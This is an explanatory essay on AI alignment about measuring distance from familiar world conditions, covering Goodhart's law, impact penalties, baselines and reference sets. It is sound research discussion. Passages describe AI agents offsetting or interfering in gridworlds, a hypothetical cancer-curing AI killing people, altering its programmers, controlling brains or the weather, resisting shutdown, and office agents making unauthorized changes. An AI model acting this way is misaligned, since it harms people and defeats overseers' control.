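# Measuring how far a world state lies from familiar conditions

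## Why anyone would measure how unfamiliar a world is

People form their judgments of good and bad while living in aging bodies among other people, working, falling ill and raising children. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, suspect that these judgments are reliable only in roughly similar conditions. They therefore advise that an AI powerful enough to remake the world should keep it fairly close to conditions people already know.

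The advice is hard to apply because "close" has no definite meaning without a way to measure it. A distance measure is a rule that compares a world state (a description of how things are at a given time, at a chosen level of detail) with familiar conditions and returns a number. The world as it was last Tuesday should score near zero, and a galaxy converted into computers that replay one happy thought should score very high. Nearly all states of practical interest fall in between, where the score depends heavily on how the rule is built.

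### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

The worry behind the advice starts with what can happen when a measure becomes a target. Suppose a school district wants its children to get a good general education. It has a test of a hundred questions, and for years the children who knew more have scored higher on it, so the district begins to judge its schools by their scores. Teachers drill the hundred questions, scores go up, and the children end up knowing less history and science than before. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the district wanted, and it was a decent one until teachers started working to raise it.

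This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem independently and earlier. The name now covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes. The extremal form matters most here. A world in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ in many other ways from the ordinary worlds in which people checked the proxy against the goal, so the relationship between proxy and goal may not hold there.

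Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. In one, the relationship between goal and proxy really does change at some point. Write G for the goal and M for the proxy. Then their simple model is

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

With the made-up values a = 90, x = 0 and y = −60, M equals G whenever M is at most 90, so anyone who has only seen such cases will conclude that the two are equal. An optimizer that raises M to 100 then gets G = 40, which is worse than the G = 60 it would have gotten at M = 60. Their own example is that a person can learn exactly how wind speed varies with height near the ground and still be wrong above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relationship is different.

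In the other case, the relationship between the proxy M and the goal G is the same everywhere, but people have only a simplified version of it. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/100 and all the observations lie between M = 0 and M = 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 over that range, so "G is about M" looks like a good summary. But G peaks at 25 when M = 50, returns to zero at M = 100, and falls without limit as M rises further.

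*New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives a human example of a correlation that fails in an extreme case. Among ordinary people, taller people tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

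*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats the numerical reward that software learns from as a proxy. It looks for the critical point past which more optimization lowers performance on the true objective, and proposes a way to quantify the damage. For general-purpose systems, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this point in advance, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what the trained system pursues. It concludes that optimization itself needs a limit. One could also draw the more modest lesson that people who cannot compute where a proxy fails may still know where they have checked it, and can ask how far a proposed world lies from there.

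That helps only with the extremal form. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest scores will give disappointing results even in ordinary conditions, because high scores are partly luck. A teacher who raises her pupils' grades by altering the records makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, and this also happens in familiar conditions.

### When there is no exact objective to miss

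All the examples so far have a G. The district, for instance, knows or could work out what a good education is, and the scores measure it imperfectly. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner denies that human values as a whole have such a standard.

Steiner argues that a person is a physical system, and that nobody can infer preferences from a physical system without first making choices. One must decide which atoms count as part of the person, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how a preference she shows in one setting should carry over to a new one. Different answers yield different preferences, and in his view several answers would remain reasonable even if we knew everything about the brain. The last post of the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*, concludes from this that one can compare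 inferred values only with other inferred values, never with the true ones.

Goodhart's law still applies here, in a changed form. People used to describe it as a proxy diverging from the true objective, while Steiner describes it as one reasonable model of human preferences diverging from the others. The models mostly agree in everyday conditions because each had to fit what people say and do in those conditions to count as reasonable. Suppose a woman visits her grandmother every Sunday. In one model she values her grandmother's company, and in another she values the feeling of company. Both models predict the same visits for forty years. But if she is offered a device that produces the feeling without her grandmother present, the two models lead to opposite advice.

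Steiner calls the range in which the models agree the domain of validity of a preference, by analogy with a physics textbook that tells the reader not to use Newtonian mechanics above a tenth of the speed of light. He also explains why an optimizer would ever want to leave it. Imagine ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a peculiar meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8. A good ordinary dinner that all ten models rate at 8 has an average of 8. So an AI that averages its models serves the peculiar meal, and if it searches through enough meals it will nearly always find one of this sort. An AI that gives more weight to the pessimistic models, or that subtracts points for disagreement, serves the dinner. (On this approach the disagreement between models can itself serve as a measure of distance.)

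Steiner's caution depends on there being no fact about which of the ten models is true. If one were true and the AI merely did not know which, averaging would be the textbook response, and a one-in-ten chance of a meal that good might be worth taking. His account also differs from the school example, where the danger of strange worlds is a low score on the real goal. Steiner thinks the whole practice of ascribing preferences to people breaks down in strange states, and he counts that as bad. On this view, a strange state that only one model rates highly is not a hidden paradise.

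One reader of the sequence saw no problem with preferences that vary by environment: he might want apples in the ancestral world, Doritos in the modern one and simulated wafers in some transhuman future, and an AI need only check which environment he is in before feeding him. Steiner replied that people lack a coherent set of preferences even within a single environment, so the problem exists before the environment changes. Another reader thought the list of modelling choices showed only that good values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. That objection seems right, since concluding that they don't exist requires the further premise that no way of making the choices is privileged, which Steiner asserts more than he proves. But the case for measuring distance does not depend on settling this dispute, because whether true values don't exist or exist but can't be found, the models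 diverge somewhere and nobody can tell which to follow.

The other half of the claim, agreement in ordinary conditions, also needs some care. In a discussion that includes *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter restates the lesson as the standard engineering practice of not trusting a model, of human values or of anything else, outside the range where experiments support it. Another commenter points out that ordinary people's values already diverge in ordinary situations, as politics shows. This is disagreement between people, whereas Steiner is concerned with disagreement between models of the same people. But an AI that acts for a whole population faces both, so familiar conditions cannot mean conditions in which every judgment agrees. At best, they are conditions in which people have some practice in living with the disagreements that arise.

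### Do human values work outside their usual range?

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, reached a similar worry from machine learning. Image classifiers and similar systems tend to do badly when inputs differ in kind from those they trained on, a problem known as distributional shift. They also make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause them. Dai saw no reason to expect the parts of the human mind that evaluate outcomes to be exempt. He suggested that they give sensible answers only in a small region of the space of possibilities, and close to random answers outside it.

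If so, even a well-meaning AI can do harm. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might offer them pleasures that parts of their motivational system cannot resist. While sincerely trying to learn what they most want, it might in effect search for inputs on which their judgment fails.

One participant in the discussion questioned whether a person's values can be wrong by their own standard. If they rank two alien situations in some arbitrary order, then that is how those values rank them, and there seems to be nothing further for them to get wrong. The same participant doubted that the ranking would be random at all, because he expected to be indifferent between two situations he couldn't understand. Dai revised his claim slightly in reply. He now thought that values apply to the mental models people build of physical reality, so when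 a situation is too alien for people to model, they have nothing to evaluate. This version of the claim is better, and it fits well with Steiner's.

Another participant raised an objection that bears more directly on how far "familiar" should extend. He agreed that quick, intuitive judgments would go badly wrong outside current environments, but he thought explicit reasoning had carried over well to environments far from the ancestral one. People whose ancestors lived in small foraging bands now reason tolerably about contract law and organ donation. They can also notice that a case is strange and slow down, which an image classifier does not do. He observed that the adversarial examples of the time were failures very close to the training data, so they are only loosely analogous to failures in distant worlds.

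Dai answered that careful reasoning can be wrong for a long time before it converges, and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive. Neither side had measurements. It is also hard to judge how well human reasoning coped with modernity, because the people who say it coped well are modern themselves. The objection still has some merit. It suggests that human judgment works in a wider range of conditions than anyone has lived in, so a measure that counts only lived conditions as familiar would be too strict. But the remark about adversarial examples implies that judgment can fail in cases very close to familiar ones, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that judgment will be reliable.

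### When every option is new

A reply under Steiner's last post raises a more practical difficulty. Sometimes every option lies outside past experience because the future differs from the past, especially when people ask an AI to invent new technologies. An engineer who wants a battery that nobody has built before is asking for a world that is unfamiliar in at least that respect. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because the world keeps changing whether or not the AI acts. Steiner concedes that methods which simply rule out certain departures from the familiar have a serious drawback for anyone with large ambitions.

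A yes-or-no test is therefore of little use here. If it requires a world state to match a past one exactly, every option fails and the test cannot rank them. People need a measure of degree that counts some differences and ignores others. The new battery is chemically unprecedented, but the life of the person whose phone runs on it may be almost unchanged. Whether the battery counts as a departure depends on whether one describes its chemistry or her life.

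### The parts of a measure

Anyone who builds a distance measure has to settle at least six things:

- the reference set, meaning the collection of past, present or imagined conditions that count as familiar (Stuart Armstrong's "human training distribution" is one proposal);
- the cut-off, the distance beyond which a world state counts as unfamiliar;
- the variables that describe a world state, such as mean income or hours worked;
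- the distance rule, which turns differences in those variables into one number;
- the population unit, that is, whether the variables describe a whole society, each household or each person;
- whether to judge only the end state or also the route, the actions and technologies that lead to it.

In one simple version, the distance of a world state w is the smallest value of d(w, r) over all r in the reference set R, where d is the distance rule. The state is unfamiliar if this distance exceeds the cut-off c.

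A town described only by its unemployment rate shows how much the measured unfamiliarity depends on these choices. In the three years that its people remember, unemployment was 4, 6 and 9 percent. Next year it will be 15 percent. The nearest remembered year is the one at 9 percent, so the distance is 6 points, which counts as unfamiliar with a cut-off of 5 but not with a cut-off of 8. If the reference set also includes a slump from the grandparents' time, when unemployment reached 14 percent, the distance shrinks to 1 point. It may grow again if the population unit is the street instead of the town, and the unemployed all live on two streets where nobody has work. The route may matter as well, if the jobs went to machines of a kind that nobody in the town had seen before.

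The same town shows how distance from the familiar differs from two similar measures. The first is the size of the change an AI makes, measured from a baseline such as what would have happened had the AI done nothing. If unemployment would have gone to 15 percent and the AI brings it down to 6, it has changed the outcome by 9 points, but the result exactly matches a year that people remember. If the AI stands idle while other causes push unemployment to 40 percent, it has changed nothing, yet the town is 31 points from the nearest of its three remembered years.

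The second is badness. Famine, war and plague are among the most familiar conditions, so a measure of distance does not detect them. Steiner accepts that bad things can happen well inside the familiar range, and that an AI therefore needs a separate way to avoid them. Unfamiliar states are also not always bad. The first society in which nearly everyone could read was unlike anything its members had known. If the arguments above are right, people's judgments about a state far from familiar conditions deserve less trust than usual, including the judgment that it would be wonderful.

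Curing cancer and ending poverty are good tests of any proposed measure, because people regularly name them as reasons to want powerful AI. Curing cancer means that effective treatments reach everyone, so almost nobody dies of the disease. Ending poverty means that nobody lives below some decent minimum of food, shelter and other necessities. Hardly anyone objects to either goal, but nobody has ever lived in a world that had achieved them. If a measure places these worlds far from the familiar, an AI that follows the advice has a reason to hold back from things nearly everyone wants. If it places them close, its builders should be able to explain why, for reasons that would not also make the galaxy of computers replaying one happy thought count as close.

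## Which conditions count as familiar, and where the cut-off falls

Whether a world without cancer counts as close to familiar conditions depends first on what the reference set includes. The set could cover the present day, all of recorded history, or a much larger range that includes situations people have only imagined.

### Today's world and recorded history

One argument for treating today's world as familiar is that the people whose judgments matter live in it. It also suits them much better than a random arrangement of matter would. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this. People have improved the world and continue to do so, and evolution fitted their desires to what was already there, such as oxygen.

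Today's world is a single state, and next year's will differ from it whatever anyone does. So "today" has to mean a range of recent years, and the length of that range can decide whether a state counts as familiar. Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, found that many regions already have a climate that would be "unknown" by late nineteenth-century standards. A thirty-year-old farmer in one of those regions has never known any other climate, so her summers are ordinary when compared with her own lifetime, even though they are unprecedented when compared with the 1880s.

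Using all of recorded history avoids having to pick a stretch, but it widens the familiar range unevenly. Health used to be much worse. Adding the fourteenth century makes it familiar for a plague to kill a third of a town, and does nothing to make a death rate below today's lowest familiar. It also brings in conditions in which nobody now alive has tested a judgment. (People at the time did, but we know their verdicts on serfdom mostly from those who could write.)

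A world without disease falls outside both sets, since everyone who has ever lived has lived among sick people. The eradication of smallpox is a precedent for eliminating one disease, but no society has yet organized its pensions, hospitals and inheritances without any disease.

### The human training distribution

The largest candidate for the set of familiar conditions is the "human training distribution", which Stuart Armstrong defines in *Beyond the human training distribution* as the real and imagined situations about which people have firm or vague preferences. The term comes from machine learning, where a training distribution is the range of examples from which a system learned.

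A disease-free world arguably falls inside the set of familiar conditions, because people have imagined one for a very long time. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, men lived without sickness until Pandora opened her jar, and the poem treats the earlier condition as the better one. Its place in the set is debatable because people have mostly imagined such a world in very little detail. Nearly everyone has a preference about whether disease should exist, but far fewer have even a vague one about a country where the median age is 75 and people inherit their parents' houses at ninety. A world state therefore fits inside the set more easily when its description is shorter.

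Armstrong marks the boundary with a story about an AI chief executive whose owners trained it to raise the share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. It has planned everything that follows. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them status, listen sympathetically and run their social media accounts very well.

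Part of the plan is new only to the AI. That part gives the shareholders something valuable while the share price falls to zero, and people can assess it by comparing what the teddies are worth to their owners with the money lost. The morality of making such creatures is new to people too, and Armstrong says he could judge it either way, depending on the details.

People judge a case like this by analogy, perhaps with pets, servants or other uses of human tissue. Their verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first and how they heard the story. Armstrong nevertheless thinks that such extrapolations seldom fail disastrously, and he doesn't propose confining the AI to his distribution. He thinks a superintelligent AI cannot stay inside it, because even an ordinary plan has odd side effects (for example, a new employee might spend her salary on making the teddies). He concludes that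 the AI must learn to extrapolate values roughly as people do.

Someone who does want a strict boundary can still use this set, but must explain why imagined situations belong in it. If Wei Dai is right that human evaluation gives almost random answers about alien situations, having a preference about an imagined world is poor evidence that the preference is any good. The set also includes worlds that people reject. Most people who hear about the galaxy of computers replaying one happy thought firmly dislike the idea, and that firm preference puts the galaxy inside the distribution. Their rejection already gives an AI a reason to avoid it, but the measure would no longer keep such worlds away by distance alone. A more cautious version would include only those imagined situations about which people's preferences stay firm as someone fills in the details. I expect a world without cancer would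 do fairly well on that test, though nobody seems to have run it.

### Reference sets and baselines

Most of the technical work on distances between world states measures from a single baseline, not from a reference set, because it began with the problem of side effects. A robot that earns a reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to spare the vase in its path, so its designers subtract a penalty for disturbing the room. In the scheme of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

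task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the state it has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. They compare three baselines:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

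Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. In the Sushi room, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as a deviation, so the agent takes the dish away to prevent it. They call this interference.

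In the Vase room, the belt carries a vase towards a fall that will break it, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to put the vase back, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off.

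A bad deviation measure causes a further problem, magnitude insensitivity. The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′). Here R is 1 if the agent can get back to the baseline state and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives values in between when the way back is long.) Breaking one vase scores 1, and so does breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at all N possible states x and averages the loss of access to them:

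d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

With two vases there are four states, and an agent that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. After it breaks both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. In general, the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)^k. The first vase adds 1/2 and the next ninety-nine together add slightly less, so the penalty grows with the number of broken vases, but far from proportionally.

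The Box room tests for this. The agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The results below are for the discounted versions of both measures.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | pass | pass | fail |
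| Unreachability | Inaction | pass | fail | fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi room and 0.98 in the Vase room. Agents that failed in those rooms scored 0, so a penalty with the wrong baseline did worse than none. One pass in the Sushi room also doesn't show that the penalty worked. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can never restore the room's starting state, and unreachability stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, says the agent arguably behaves well there "for the wrong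 reason".

The researchers also chose β for each combination by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. Designers have no such score outside a gridworld, so the tests are weak evidence that a designer could set the penalty correctly in practice, though they are good evidence about which incentives a baseline creates.

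Doing nothing is also an odd baseline for some tasks. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilling some coffee seems minor by comparison. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that people sometimes want offsetting. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. They conclude that existing baselines either permit both good and bad offsetting or remove both. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts stepwise inaction because it penalizes each effect only once and doesn't penalize inaction.

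Researchers working on language-model agents have instead usually looked for side effects when they evaluate an agent, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorized. These occurred in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. Authorization works as a standard in an office, where someone can write down who may delete which file, but it is much harder to apply to a cure for cancer, whose consequences nobody could list in advance.

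### Curing cancer and holding everything else still

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a hypothetical example of offsetting at that scale. Suppose people ask a powerful AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and it measures impact as distance from the world in which it does nothing. The cure lowers the death rate, which counts as impact, so the AI then kills enough people to keep the annual death statistics where they were.

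The same measure rewards keeping the rest of the world on the course it would have taken had the AI stayed idle. The AI might alter its programmers so that they do what they would have done anyway, spread through other galaxies to hold them to their expected course, or set up a system to control the weather so that its later actions can't disturb it. Exempting everything that follows from the cure would also exempt the destruction of the biosphere if the cure were a self-replicating organism that went on to consume it. According to Arbital, separating the acceptable consequences from the others probably requires judging which ones are good, and low impact was appealing because it seemed to avoid such judgments.

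Replacing the baseline with a reference set helps somewhat. Take a country with 100 deaths a year per 10,000 people, 20 of them from cancer, and ignore the fact that the people saved will die later of something else. A cure brings the figure to 80. The deviation from inaction is then 20, so an AI that minimizes it has a reason to cause 20 other deaths. Suppose the rate has varied between 85 and 130 in recorded history. The distance from the nearest familiar value is only 5, so the AI has a reason to cause only 5 deaths. If it just has to stay within a cut-off of 6, it has no reason to kill anyone. But with a cut-off of 3, it must leave some patients untreated, abandon the cure or cause 2 deaths elsewhere.

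Using a reference set can also reintroduce an incentive to interfere. If people invent something that takes their society outside the familiar range, an AI that minimizes total distance has a reason to stop them. One could instead penalize the AI only for the distance it adds, by subtracting the distance the world would have had without the AI. This requires a baseline as well as a reference set, and it brings back some of the difficulties of defining inaction.

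*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) considers penalizing distance from a set of worlds that have no cancer and no terrible side effects, rather than distance from the world without the AI. The lower death rate that comes with having no cancer is then part of the target, so the AI gains nothing by reversing it. Distance is a weighted sum of differences over a huge number of variables, from air pressure to stock prices.

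This set describes what ought to happen, rather than what people know or what would happen by default, so somebody has to decide which side effects are terrible before the AI starts. Armstrong's own objection is that an AI can always match a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but may have no way to reach any of the ideal worlds. If it can't reach one, it has to trade one kind of shortfall against another. His example is an AI that takes control of every human brain. This moves a few variables away from the ideal, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but lets the AI arrange human behavior to match the ideal on all the rest. If an honest cure leaves 200 equally weighted variables one unit off and brain control leaves 5, brain control counts as closer to the ideal.

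### Where to put the cut-off

A historical maximum and a percentile are both natural cut-offs, but they can classify the same condition differently. Suppose a country has a hundred years of figures for growth in income per person. The highest, 9 percent, came in the rebound after a war, and growth exceeded 4 percent in only five of the years. If an AI proposes a plan that would produce 7 percent growth, the plan counts as familiar under the historical maximum but not under the 95th percentile.

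The maximum depends on a single year, whose value may be a freak or a clerical error, and it can only rise as the records get longer. The percentile is steadier, but it classifies five years that people lived through as unfamiliar. Which is better depends on why precedent matters. The maximum makes sense if people can learn to judge a condition from one occurrence, while the percentile is more suitable if they need repeated experience.

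The cut-off also needs a unit. Hawkins and colleagues divide the change in local temperature by the amount it normally varies. Climate Lab Book's *From the familiar to the unknown* reports that northern America has warmed more than tropical America, but that the change stands out more clearly in the tropics. With made-up figures, a rise of 1.5 degrees in the north, where temperatures usually vary by 1 degree, gives a ratio of 1.5, and a rise of 0.8 degrees in the tropics, where they usually vary by 0.2, gives a ratio of 4. A cut-off of 1 degree would flag only the north, while a cut-off at a ratio of 2 would flag only the tropics. The ratio seems the better guide to familiarity, since people used to large temperature swings have practice dealing with them.

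No cut-off sorts good outcomes from doubtful ones perfectly. For example, suppose ten plans lie at distances 1 to 10. People would welcome seven of them, but reasonable models of people's values differ on the other three, at distances 4, 7 and 9. A cut-off of 3 excludes all three doubtful plans but also four good ones, while a cut-off of 8 excludes only one good plan but admits two doubtful ones.

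Designers who use a penalty face the same choice when they set its strength, because too strong a penalty leaves the agent idle and too weak a penalty leaves it dangerous. They could start with a very strong penalty and relax it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that this works only if some range of strengths is both safe and useful, and the designers can tell when they have left it. That may be hard, since some harms may take years to appear. Lindner and colleagues add that relaxing the penalty in fixed steps might skip the safe range.

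The measure need not be accurate everywhere. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent that stays within its tolerance needs correct distances mainly inside that region. Far outside it, the measure only has to return a large value. Crossing the cut-off could also lead the AI to consult people instead of abandoning the plan, as both Arbital and Lindner and colleagues suggest for impact measures. A strict cut-off would then have much smaller drawbacks. But people would be reviewing the cases in which their judgment is least tested, so their approval should count for less than it would for an ordinary plan.

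### Updating the reference set

The reference set cannot stay fixed forever. If it had been closed in 1900, a world without smallpox would always count as unfamiliar. But if each new state joins the set as soon as it arrives, the cut-off limits only the size of a single step. With a cut-off of 5, an AI can move the world 4 units, and once that state has joined the set, move it another 4. After ten such steps in the same direction, each within the cut-off, the world is 40 units from where it began.

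Stepwise inaction has a closely related defect, which Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) illustrates with a car. The agent accelerates along a straight road towards its destination, and if it does nothing after that, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen and may receive one for stopping. Under the original baseline, in which the car never left, the collision still counts as an impact.

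Her remedy is to keep the original baseline and reward the agent in every state where its task remains accomplished, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task. Where that isn't feasible, she suggests resetting the baseline only when the agent earns its task reward. Lindner and colleagues object that the first remedy's continuing reward may lead the agent to ignore later side effects and resist shutdown.

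The reference set could also grow more slowly than the AI acts. New conditions might join it only after people had lived in them long enough to discover what they disliked and change their minds. That might take a few years for a new painkiller, and more than a generation for a change in how long people live. This delay fits the reason for measuring familiarity, but people also get used to bad conditions. An AI that chooses their conditions therefore has some influence over what they will later accept. Armstrong's distribution is more vulnerable to this influence because it includes imagined situations. An AI could enlarge it without changing anything physical, by telling people enough stories about sentient teddy bears.

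## Choosing the variables that describe the world

Once people have agreed which years count as familiar, they still have to choose which variables to record for each year. The possibilities include the price of bread, the number of funerals and the position of every grain of sand in the Sahara, and a measure can use only some of them. Two measures with the same reference set can lead to opposite conclusions about a plan because they use different variables.

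### A box in a space of many variables

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes one approach, which is to describe the world by millions or billions of variables that are as unlike one another as possible. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list of values for a world w is its world vector, V_w, and two worlds with the same vector count as the same.

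Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

which has the same form as Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for side effects, with u as the task reward, R as the measure of impact and μ in place of β. The reward has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so the AI cannot justify a huge impact by doing its task extremely well. To find R, the AI compares the case in which people switched it on, X, with the case in which they did not, ¬X:

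R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any world vector. Suppose there are only two variables, whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher. Without the AI, all four combinations have a probability of 25 percent. If the AI's plan would raise one of them to 40 percent and lower the others to 20 percent each, then R is 0.15. If u is at most 1 and μ is 10, the penalty μR is 1.5, so the AI does better by staying idle.

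Armstrong and Levinstein picture the permitted vectors as a box in a space with one dimension for each variable. The box surrounds the world without the AI, and they hope it contains only safe worlds. For a measure of familiarity, the box would instead surround the values in the reference set, either one variable at a time or in combination. Armstrong and Levinstein want many variables because an AI that gains great power should find it very hard to leave them all undisturbed. They admit that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the box has to prevent it from gaining that control.

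The variables don't need a clear meaning. Designers could define the Shanghai stock exchange figure as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without that exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but its signal would still help to sort worlds into groups. This may be good enough for restraining an AI, but it is less useful for measuring familiarity, because a variable then has to describe something about the conditions in which people live and make judgments.

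Taking the maximum can also miss a large change that is spread over many vectors. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up with any of 1,000 vectors, and that with the AI it is equally likely to end up with any of 1,000 different ones. No single probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001, even though the two futures have no vectors in common. More variables make this worse, because they spread the same probability over more vectors. Adding up the sizes of all the changes and halving the total would give 1, the largest value possible. The formula works much better against an AI that forces the world into one particular state, because the probability of that state's vector rises to nearly 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one option and expect that softer versions could work too.

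### The temperature on Venus

Each variable also needs a weight, which depends on the aim of the measure. Armstrong considers an AI that cures cancer and also makes the surface of Venus one degree warmer. If the aim is to avoid harmful side effects, the weight on Venus's temperature should be tiny, because people would accept that change in exchange for a cure. If the aim is to keep the AI from having any large impact, the weight should be enormous, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm a planet, and even one degree would show that the attempt to limit its impact had failed.

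Suppose a plan changes the temperature on Venus by one degree and raises unemployment by 3 percentage points. The weights here are made up, and each point of unemployment counts as 1. If a degree on Venus counts as 0.001, the total distance is 3.001. If it counts as 1,000, the total is 1,003.

Someone measuring familiarity has reason to give the temperature of Venus a small weight. People formed their views on friendship, work and illness without relying on it, so those views should hold up just as well if it changes. A warmer Venus would still be an excellent sign of unusual power, and it may be worth having alarms for such signs, but they should be separate from the description of people's lives. Otherwise a village where nothing has changed could count as deeply unfamiliar because Venus had warmed.

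### Why very fine variables fail

Even if a billion variables work well, describing every particle would cause a problem, because many processes are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Switching on a computer moves some air molecules, and after enough time storms arrive on different days than they would have. At that level of detail, every action and every decision not to act changes nearly everything.

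A complete description of the world also makes the comparison between X and ¬X useless. It includes whether the AI is running, so every fully described world has zero probability under one of the two, as Armstrong and Levinstein note. With a reference set, a complete description makes every option fail, because no arrangement of particles ever recurs and so none can match the set exactly.

Fine variables can do more than add the same noise to every comparison. They can also change the ranking, so that an unusual state measures as closer to familiar conditions than an ordinary one does. Suppose a town records whether it rained on each of the 365 days of the year, and in an ordinary year each day has a 40 percent chance of rain, independent of the others. Two ordinary years differ on a given day with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, or on about 175 days in total. A year with no rain differs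 from an ordinary year only on the days when the ordinary year had rain, which is about 146 days, so this count places the rainless year closer to an ordinary year than another ordinary year is.

The number of rainy days gives the right answer because it falls between about 127 and 165 in nearly all ordinary years and is zero in the terrible one. This coarser variable works better because it leaves out which days were wet, and the town's crops and reservoirs mostly don't depend on that.

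Even coarse variables can be chaotic, as when a tiny event decides who governs a country. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly as a result, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins a very close election. They don't want this to count as a high impact, since many small events could have swung the result, so their formula compares probabilities rather than outcomes. If the AI cannot foresee the effect of the apricots, its estimate of Alice's chances is the same whether or not it makes the breakfast.

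An AI with better foresight gets a different score for serving the same breakfast. If it knew that serving apricots would get Alice elected, serving them would change her chances a great deal. That seems right, because the AI would be choosing the winner. But foresight also makes it more dangerous to include fine-grained variables in a penalty. An AI that can predict its effect on each day's rain, and is penalized for every change, has a reason to take control of the weather, one of the outcomes Arbital warned about. It has much less reason to do so if it is penalized only for changes in average rainfall over thirty years.

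### Counting every property

Chaos rules out the finest descriptions but leaves an immense number of coarser ones. A theorem by Satosi Watanabe shows that we cannot avoid choosing among them by counting every property that two worlds share.

Take three worlds: last year, the year before, and the galaxy of computers replaying one happy thought. If we count each property as the set of worlds that have it, there are eight possible properties. One set is empty, three contain one world, three contain two, and one contains all three. Last year and the year before share exactly two of these properties. One is the set of just those two years, which might correspond to "has living people", and the other is the set of all three worlds, which might correspond to "contains matter".

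But last year and the galaxy also share exactly two properties, "contains matter" and "either is last year or has no living people". The second property picks out a set as definite as any other, even though it sounds absurd. The year before and the galaxy also share two, so each world resembles each of the others to the same degree. With n objects there are 2ⁿ possible properties, and any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Watanabe named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

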